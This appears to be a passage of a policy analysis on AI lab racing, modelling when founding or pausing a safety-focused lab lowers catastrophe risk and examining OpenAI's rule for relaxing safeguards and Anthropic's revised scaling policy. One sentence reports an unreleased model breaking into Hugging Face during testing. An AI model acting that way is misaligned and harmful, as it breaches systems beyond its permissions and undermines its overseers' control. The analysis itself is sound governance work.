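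Amodei also replies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab that sped up the field in its early years used up months that were worth relatively little, though they still had some value because governments could also have prepared during them.

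### The break-even chance of leading

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful group does not found a lab. If the group does found one, the new lab has a 30 percent chance of leading the field, and in that case the risk is 10 percent. These numbers are invented. A planner who assumes that the other labs will be as dangerous as before gets:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent

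Founding the lab seems to cut the risk by three percentage points. With fixed probabilities like these, founding the lab would seem to help even if it had only a 1 percent chance of leading, because at worst nothing would change.

Now suppose that the new competitor makes the other labs hurry, so that the risk is 24 percent if one of them leads. The total becomes:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 24 = 19.8 percent

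Almost all of the benefit has gone. To find the chance of leading at which founding the lab makes no difference, call that chance p and set the risk with the new lab equal to the risk without it:

10p + 24(1 − p) = 20

p = (24 − 20) / (24 − 10) ≈ 0.29

The top of the fraction is the harm the new lab does by making the others hurry, and the bottom is how much safer the world is if the new lab leads instead of one of them. A 30 percent chance of leading is barely enough, and only if the new lab stays careful in the faster race. If competition raised the risk under the new lab's leadership from 10 to 11 percent, the total risk would be 20.1 percent and the group should have stayed out.

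The disagreements between Amodei and his critics are largely about which numbers belong in this formula.

| Assumption | Risk if another lab leads | Risk if the new lab leads | Break-even chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 10% | 29% |
| The early speed-up did little harm | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| The speed-up is severe | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| The new lab's methods have an even chance of working | 24% | 17% | 57% |
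| No one can make powerful AI safe | 24% | 24% | None is high enough |
| The other labs become safer overall | 18% | 10% | Any chance will do |

The second row fits Amodei's point about timing, and the last row shows what he hopes the Race to the Top will achieve. In the fourth row, the 17 percent is the average of 10 percent if the methods work and 24 percent if they don't. Alexander's objection matches the fifth row, in which the new lab increases the risk even if it is certain to lead.

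The new lab's chance of leading and its effect on the others are also connected, as Amodei's remark about being ahead implies. Suppose that the speed-up is proportional to the chance of leading. A weaker lab with a 15 percent chance would then raise the risk from the others to 22 percent, for a total of 20.2 percent. A stronger lab with a 60 percent chance would raise the risk from the others to 28 percent, but the total would fall to 17.2 percent. On this assumption, founding a careful lab increases the total risk if the lab is weak and reduces it if the lab is strong. The result could easily change if rivals ignored weak competitors and reacted sharply to strong ones.

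EDT and CDT give the same answers throughout this example, since the new lab causes the speed-up.

### How Gan's labs decide how fast to go

The break-even example assumes that a new lab raises the risk from the other labs by four points, but in Gan's model the size of this effect comes from the labs' incentives. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

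Each lab uses a fraction of its computing power, called its research share, to make models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and serving customers takes the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore has more computing power when it reaches the later stages, and the takeoff period grows only from 18 to about 22 months.

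Safety knowledge builds up each month, and a year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Using a capable model adds some risk each month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody knows its properties yet. A lab that slows down spends more months exposed to each model, but it also knows more by the time it builds the next one. With Gan's main figures, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the risk.

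A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a large commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize instead of one third.

Each lab then picks the research share that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Gan measures the benefit of slowing down by how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard over the takeoff period, and calls this the value of a month, V. Identical labs stop speeding up when:

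V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

The first term reflects impatience. When one of three labs speeds up, it adds a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together, but it gets the full benefit of its earlier arrival. It therefore accepts three times as much danger per month saved as the labs would accept if they all moved together. The second term is the added incentive to speed up that comes from competing, which grows with the number of rivals a lab could take the prize from.

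With three labs, Gan uses 0.25 percent for r, 7.5 percent for κ and one half for π. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. A lab keeps speeding up until a month of delay would reduce the hazard by that much. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs would do best to stop speeding up when a month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.25 percent, because changing speed together cannot change who wins.

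Each new lab raises this threshold for all labs, from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, and a higher threshold means a faster race.

| Number of labs | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan scales the danger so that, if all labs use a given research share, the total risk does not depend on the number of labs. The rise from 53 to 81 percent therefore comes entirely from labs racing harder. When each new lab instead adds its own full amount of danger, each lab may slow down, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated. In the table, adding a third lab does much more harm than adding a fourth, largely because four labs have already reached the 95 percent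 limit and have no more computing power to move into the race.

These are scenario calculations, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, where the forecasting group AI Futures Project offers them only "for the sake of example". Gan then chose κ so that three labs would use a 50 percent research share. The model therefore assumes the 75 percent risk with three labs and calculates how the risk changes with the number of labs. The size of that change probably depends heavily on the starting risk. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

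### Adding a careful lab to the model

Gan's model treats all labs as identical, so it leaves out the main reason for founding Anthropic, which was that it would be more careful than other labs. A rough adjustment to the model shows how much the new lab's extra care would have to reduce risk.

Suppose a third lab joins two others, and its own systems are perfectly safe but it competes just as fast as they do. In Gan's set-up, each of three labs contributes a third of the total hazard. Removing the new lab's third lowers the risk from 75 percent to 1 − 0.25^(2/3), or about 60 percent. That is still higher than the 53 percent risk with two labs, because the two original labs are now racing much harder. On these figures, a new lab that races at full speed has to make the other labs safer, as well as its own systems, to justify its existence.

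Anthropic hopes to do this by publishing safety research, but labs in Gan's model do not learn from one another in this way. Gan does report how the risk changes when safety research becomes more productive at every lab. With three labs, the risk falls to 59 percent if the research is 1.5 times as productive and to 44 percent if it is twice as productive. To bring the risk below 53 percent, the third lab would have to make everyone's safety research between 1.5 and 2 times as productive. That would be a lot for one lab to achieve, but it may be possible if the lab does much of the field's best safety work and its rivals use the results.

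The adjustment also leaves out any effect the new lab has on governments. If the lab's evidence persuaded them to limit the whole industry, the benefit could be much larger than that of its own research.

### Labs that draw on the same resources

Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead have firms share a fixed pool of resources. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

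Anthropic partly fits both models. Its founding team had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, so the new company moved scarce talent within the industry. But it has also brought in its own money and computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that with few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed.

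Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer of them than the same critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which the harm from a catastrophe that would hit all the competitors does not affect when each one decides to move.

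This is uncomfortably close to the founding argument. Each firm is right that the race would continue without it, but the race continues because the other firms reason the same way. Unlike the firms in these models, Anthropic says it aims to lower the risk and not just to win. It still has to check whether "coming regardless" describes something outside the industry's control or just the combined result of many such decisions.

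Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one kind of new entrant, a government project that put safety ahead of speed, could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. Unlike Anthropic, such a project would not need to win customers or investors. Amodei thinks Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads.

### When the argument convinces a second group

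Others in AI shared the Anthropic founders' worry about a careless race. In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). A group that finds the argument for founding a safety-focused lab convincing therefore has some evidence that another group will too.

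Suppose there are two labs, and two other groups are each deciding in secret whether to found one. Gan's figures give the following risks of catastrophe.

| | Second group stays out | Second group founds a lab |
|---|---|---|
| First group stays out | 53% | 75% |
| First group founds a lab | 75% | 81% |

Under CDT, the first group takes the second group's decision as given. By founding a lab, it raises the risk by either 22 or 6 percentage points, depending on that decision. Under EDT, if the groups are certain to decide alike, the choice is between two labs and four, so founding a lab is associated with a 28-point increase.

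The correlation would probably be weaker in practice. Suppose each group has a 50 percent chance of founding a lab, and an 80 percent chance of making the same decision as the other. Under EDT, the expected risk is 79.8 percent if the first group founds a lab (0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 75) and 57.4 percent if it stays out (0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 75), a difference of 22.4 points. Under CDT, the second group has a 50 percent chance of founding a lab whatever the first group does, so the expected risks are 78 and 64 percent, a difference of 14 points.

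Both theories count against founding a lab in this example because all the labs are identical. Suppose instead that the first group expects its careful approach to reduce the risk by 18 points. CDT then favours founding the lab, since 18 is more than 14. EDT favours staying out if the second lab would be no more careful than the existing ones, since 18 is less than 22.4. But if the second lab would be as careful as the first, it would also reduce the risk by 18 points (assuming for simplicity that the benefits add up). The second group is 60 percentage points more likely to found its lab if the first group does, which adds 10.8 points to the expected benefit. The total of 28.8 points is more than 22.4, so EDT favours founding the lab.

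With these numbers, the second lab's care has to be worth a little over 7 points for EDT to favour founding. The first group therefore needs to consider who the argument persuades. It might mostly appeal to people unusually worried about safety, or it might give people who already want to build powerful AI a respectable reason to do so.

If the second group instead founds its lab because it saw the first lab attract staff and investors, the second lab's effects also count under CDT, to the extent that this lab would not have existed otherwise.

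## OpenAI's rule for adjusting safeguards when a rival lowers its own

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling its most dangerous models. If a rival goes ahead with a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the framework explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements, subject to four conditions.

The rule covers AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. High models need sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models also need safeguards during development.

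### The trigger and the conditions

The rule applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area, but only if it judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back up that claim.

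OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The full text also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it, and development is much harder for an outsider to confirm than release.

OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The rule does not require anyone outside the company to confirm the rival's lapse or check the effect on overall risk.

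### Whether the rule survives

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has no rule about relaxing safeguards when a rival does, and its test for deployment does not mention rivals. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further protection. This could limit how far the company relaxes its safeguards, as long as its standard for "acceptable" does not loosen along with the rest of the industry's.

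OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework when it announced the new framework, saying that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability.

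On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework and linking to the April 2025 update, so the rule was still part of its policy.

### The case for the rule and against it

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected system could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Safeguards can also be expensive. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power those runs use. A lab that pays for such safeguards alone may lose customers to a less careful one, and if the dangerous customers leave too, the safeguards do little to reduce the risk to the world.

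Writing the exception down also has some merit. A company under commercial pressure might quietly abandon an unconditional promise, whereas this rule requires OpenAI to announce the change and explain why its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rule does cover Critical systems, but it only lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, not drop them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how the two provisions fit together.

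Another objection is that OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is hard to verify. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders cannot tell how much protection OpenAI's standard requires, they will struggle to tell whether it requires more than the rival's.

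### What marginal risk leaves out

The rule is in the framework's "Marginal risk" section. The marginal risk of an act is the risk it adds to what other developers' systems already impose. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, an equally capable OpenAI model may add little risk. This reasoning also affects ordinary releases, because the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

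The argument is stronger for misuse than for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Attackers can choose the least protected model, so a second one with slightly better protection may make little difference to them. But if two models each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster on their own initiative, the total risk is almost 4 percent, nearly double the risk from one. OpenAI distinguishes between these dangers when it chooses safeguards, but it applies the same adjustment rule to both.

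The rule also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. That is reasonable for what the rival has already done, since OpenAI cannot undo another company's release, but less so for what the rival and other labs will do next.

Suppose that relaxing would add 0.5 percentage points of risk from OpenAI's own system. A third lab has a 40 percent chance of relaxing if OpenAI holds firm and a 70 percent chance if OpenAI relaxes, and its relaxing would add another 4 points. These numbers are invented. A fixed-probability assessment uses the same chance for the third lab in both cases, so it finds an increase of only 0.5 points. Allowing for the third lab's reaction, the increase is:

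0.5 + (0.7 − 0.4) × 4 = 1.7 points

EDT and CDT both give 1.7 if the third lab is reacting to OpenAI. If it is instead reacting to the original rival and tends to reach the same conclusions as OpenAI, EDT still gives 1.7 but CDT gives 0.5.

The rule might also affect whether a rival lowers its safeguards at all. A rival that knows OpenAI may follow can expect a smaller commercial advantage from doing so, but it also has less reason to worry about looking reckless than it would if OpenAI never relaxed its own safeguards. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

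### When two labs hold the same rule

Labs borrow from one another's safety frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic has also made commitments that refer to its competitors, which raises the question of what would happen if two labs both had a rule like OpenAI's.

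Suppose lab B's system has a risk level of 1 and lab A's has a risk level of 0.6. Suppose also that "more protective" means having at most 95 percent of the other lab's risk, and that each lab relaxes its safeguards as far as this limit allows. Assuming that labs relax this far is pessimistic, because OpenAI's rule permits adjustments but doesn't require them.

If both labs measure risk accurately, lab A relaxes to 0.95. Lab B could then relax only to 95 percent of 0.95, or about 0.90, and it is already above that. Neither lab can pass the other, so the process stops after one step. Total risk still rises from 1.6 to 1.95 if the two levels add together.

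Now suppose that each lab overestimates the other's risk by 20 percent. Lab A measures lab B's actual risk of 1 as 1.2 and relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 95 percent of that, or 1.14. Lab B measures this as about 1.37 and relaxes to 1.30. Lab A then relaxes to 1.48. Each adjustment multiplies the risk by 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, so risk keeps rising until the labs have no safeguards left to remove, even though each lab sincerely believes throughout that it is the more careful one.

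More generally, let k be the fraction of the other lab's risk that the rule allows and e the fraction by which each lab overestimates that risk. The level keeps rising if:

k × (1 + e) > 1

If each lab keeps its risk at 95 percent of its estimate of the other's (k = 0.95), overestimating by about 5.3 percent is enough to cancel the margin. To be safe against overestimates of 20 percent, the labs would have to stay at or below about 83 percent of each other's estimated risk. OpenAI does not say how much more protective than its rival it must be.

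The labs may also make different errors or misjudge their own systems. The important factor is then how much the level grows after each lab has responded once.

| Measurement errors | Growth after one response from each lab | Does the climb continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs are accurate | × 0.90 | No |
| Both overestimate the other's risk by 20% | × 1.30 | Yes |
| One overestimates by 20%, the other is accurate | × 1.08 | Yes |
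| One overestimates by 20%, the other underestimates by 10% | × 0.97 | No |
| Both underestimate their own risk by 20% | × 1.41 | Yes |

In the third row, one lab measures perfectly and still takes part in the climb, because the other lab's mistakes make that lab's own system riskier. The last row may be the most realistic. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab that can misjudge a model it built and can test freely may judge a rival's model even less accurately.

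If a lab relaxes its safeguards after a high reading but does not tighten them again after a low one, even random errors with no bias will eventually push the level up the same steps, only more slowly.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this, depending on what the company compares each change with. A 14 percent rise in risk might not seem meaningful, but six such rises in a row would more than double it. If OpenAI compared every change with the level of risk before any lab relaxed its safeguards, it would notice the accumulated increase. If it compared each change with the most recent level, every step could look small. Successive releases of open weights raise the same problem.

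### Why shared measurement would help

The climb depends on each lab believing that the other is riskier. If both labs had to use the same figures, they could not both believe this.

The figures would not have to be accurate to prevent repeated relaxation. Suppose an outside auditor measures both labs, is right about lab A and always overestimates lab B's risk by 20 percent. Lab B's true level is 1, so the auditor reports 1.2 and lab A relaxes to 95 percent of that, or 1.14. Lab B may now relax only until its own reported figure reaches 95 percent of 1.14, or about 1.08. That figure is already 1.2, so lab B cannot relax, and the auditor's mistake has allowed only one unjustified step.

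For this to work, the auditor needs similar access to both companies and must apply the same method each time. The information OpenAI promises to share would help, but a rival that has just cut its safeguards has little reason to share its own records. A simpler protection would be a maximum level of risk that each lab sets for itself and will not exceed, whatever its rivals do.

### Do competitors copy each other's risks?

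In the July 2026 race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The players were recruited online, and each played a company. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 units each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who had always chosen unsafe development faced that maximum, and a player who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum.

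Participants often made unsafe choices even when the danger was high. From the second round on, they did so an average of 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two groups.

In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 to 70 percent. The link was weaker in the preregistered statistical model, where the odds were about 1.3 times as high and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That model allows for some pairs playing more unsafely than others throughout, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions from one round to the next.

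The researchers also compared four strategies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move, and starting unsafe and then copying. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, starting safe and then copying was the only one of the four that was a best response to itself. With lower maximum risks, the strategies that started unsafe were best responses to themselves instead. Two players who start safe and copy each other stay safe for the whole race, so copying a rival does not have to lead to unsafe play.

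The game differs from the situation OpenAI's rule covers in several ways. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster caused by an AI model could harm everyone. Players also had only two options, so they could not take more risk while staying slightly safer than their opponent, as OpenAI promises to do. And companies have safety staff, boards and regulators, while these participants had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake.

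The experiment provides some evidence that a competitor's risk-taking can lead others to take more risk even without a rule that permits a response, but it cannot show how strongly a company would react. It also doesn't test the mistake behind the rise from 1.14 to 1.48, because players could see exactly what their opponents had chosen and how much risk those opponents had built up. A version that gave players only a noisy estimate of each other's risk, with and without a shared auditor, would come closer to testing that mistake.

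## Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause

OpenAI's rule depends on what a rival has already done, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 because it thought rivals were likely to press ahead without strong safeguards.

Since September 2023, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, under a voluntary safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer described this as a promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors were doing.

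Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It also publishes nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

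Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect in July. Anthropic is now obliged to pause in only a few cases, but it says in this version that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires this.

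### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) explained the change and assessed how the original policy had worked in the same announcement. The company said the policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents.

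Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone.

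Anthropic's main reason, though, is its claim that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

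Chris Painter, policy director at METR, which evaluates AI models, told Time that the change was understandable. But he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger might grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

### Three conditional commitments

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

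| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
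| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two commitments to delay cover situations in which Anthropic's argument against pausing fails. If Anthropic is well ahead, no careless rival can set the pace during a short delay. If all its rivals are careful, there is no careless rival for a pause to help.

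The table leaves out the case where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one close rival has weak safeguards or cannot show that its safeguards are strong. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, however dangerous its own model is.

Anthropic may already be in that position. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a November 10 filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic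 risk from those models was low. Yet Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will have such a model soon.

### When marginal risk decides the matter

Outside those situations, Anthropic may justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies already impose. If it concludes that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on this argument, its risk report must cover four extra topics:

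- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, whose board need not approve such a decision in advance. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

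However, none of the four topics covers how competitors would respond to the decision. Anthropic defines the argument as one about risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks may be avoidable. If rivals would slow down or improve their safeguards when Anthropic paused, part of the background risk depends on Anthropic's own choice. To check the argument, a board would need two estimates of the industry's total risk, one if Anthropic pauses and one if it goes ahead.

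### What the company would have to estimate

Anthropic's claim is about what a pause would cause, so it allows for the risk landscape to change with the company's choice. But the company does not put numbers on it in the policy. To test it, one would need to know:

- how much risk Anthropic's own systems would add if it continued
- whether rivals would speed up, slow down or change their safeguards
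- how many of its customers, employees and chips would go to them
- how much safety research it would lose, and how much of that work rivals would have used
- whether a pause would make governments more or less likely to act
- how long the pause would last, and what would allow it to end

Parts of the claim are weaker than they sound. If Anthropic paused, the fastest remaining lab would set the pace, and that might not be the one with the weakest protections. A lab can also keep studying safety after it stops training stronger models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, but a lab that paused alone would still have those models to study. It would lose more if the pause lasted years, because its models would become less like its rivals' models and its revenue would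 fall.

The loss of influence is also a matter of degree. Amodei says that a company that isn't leading can still draw others towards better safety practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks the standards Anthropic sets are still far too low to justify the extra speed, and that it could set them from second place.

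### One lab slows down in Gan's model

Gan calculates what happens when one of three identical racing labs slows down and the other two choose their best response, assuming a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

| The lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only this lab slows | Risk if every lab adopts this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
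| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row, which is close to a complete pause, uses the share that would be best for the labs if they all had to adopt the same one. The restrained lab achieves only about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring, but it still reduces the risk by 18 points.

Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own systems. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and converts the total H into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, each of the three labs contributes about 0.46. If one lab slowed to the 0.06 percent share and the others did not react, its contribution would fall to about 0.02 and the risk would be:

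1 − e^(−(0.02 + 0.46 + 0.46)) ≈ 61 percent

The rivals remove the other four points by slowing down. They slow down because two labs, instead of three, now compete to lead the market. Each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. It also has slightly more to gain from getting ahead of its one remaining competitor, but with Gan's figures the increase in what it could lose matters more. A lab now accepts another month of delay if that reduces the hazard by at least about 7.5 percent, down from about 8.3 percent.

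A smaller prize can reverse this result. Under Gan's formula, the two rivals would speed up in response to a near-complete pause by one lab if the prize were worth less than the basic value that each lab keeps without winning. Gan's main figures set the prize at three times that value.

In this calibration, however, faster rivals alone would not make the pause harmful. Even if both raised their research share to the 95 percent maximum, the total risk would be about 68 percent, below the original 75. For lost safety work to make the pause harmful, it would have to add more than 18 points of risk.

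To add that much, the loss would have to make the rivals' systems about two thirds more dangerous. Gan calculates that if safety research produced a quarter less knowledge at every lab and nobody changed speed, the risk in the three-lab race would rise from 75 to 86 percent, which corresponds to about 40 percent more hazard. This suggests that an increase of two thirds would require safety research to produce roughly a third less knowledge. A smaller loss could be enough if it also made the rivals go faster, and in Gan's model three racing labs go to maximum speed when safety research produces a quarter less knowledge.

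One lab's pause could do this much damage if that lab produced much of the safety knowledge its rivals relied on, and then stopped producing most of it. Anthropic might be such a lab, but it would need to show that a pause would end its safety work, not just its capabilities work.

The 18-point margin also depends on the starting risk. If the race carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, removing one lab's hazard would lower it to about 18 or 19 percent before rivals reacted. Lost safety work would then need to add only six or seven points to cancel the benefit.

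### What the model omits

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down keeps doing all of its safety research. Customer revenue plays no part in the labs' decisions, so a paused lab cannot run out of money, and its staff and chips never move to a rival. Anthropic expects a pause to do harm mainly through these losses of research, money, staff and chips. The model therefore shows how large that harm would have to be, but not whether it would happen.

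The assumption that the labs are identical matters too. If Anthropic's systems are safer than its rivals', it contributes less than a third of the hazard, so a pause removes less and the direct case for one is weaker. If a lab's own systems carried no risk, pausing would reduce risk only through its rivals' reaction, which accounts for four points in Gan's main case.

Other omissions could make a pause look worse than it is. The model leaves out how governments might respond if a leading company stopped because it couldn't make its next system safe. It also leaves out foreign rivals, which could take the lead or become easier to negotiate with. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so the model cannot represent a lab that stops for a few months and then resumes.

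### A pause and a policy of pausing

The calculation so far gives the value of a single pause at the time the company decides whether to make it. A known policy of pausing has further effects, because rivals, staff and regulators can respond to it before the company uses it. According to Anthropic, its promise led its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement and encouraged other companies to write similar frameworks. It had these effects without Anthropic having to show that any pause would reduce risk.

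A promise can therefore be worth making even if keeping it would do harm. To use invented numbers, suppose the promise has a 20 percent chance of forcing a pause, and the pause would raise the total risk, as Anthropic fears, by 3 points. That adds 0.6 points to the expected risk. If staff and rivals respond to the promise in ways that cut the risk by 1 point, the promise reduces the risk by 0.4 points overall.

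When the time comes to pause, the lab has already had the benefit of its promise, and pausing would add 3 points of risk. CDT favours breaking the promise, and so does EDT if the lab already knows how everyone responded and its choice is no evidence of what others will do now. But rivals and employees can work this out in advance. If their doubts halve the benefit to 0.5 points, making the promise would increase the risk by 0.1 points even for a lab that fully intended to keep it.

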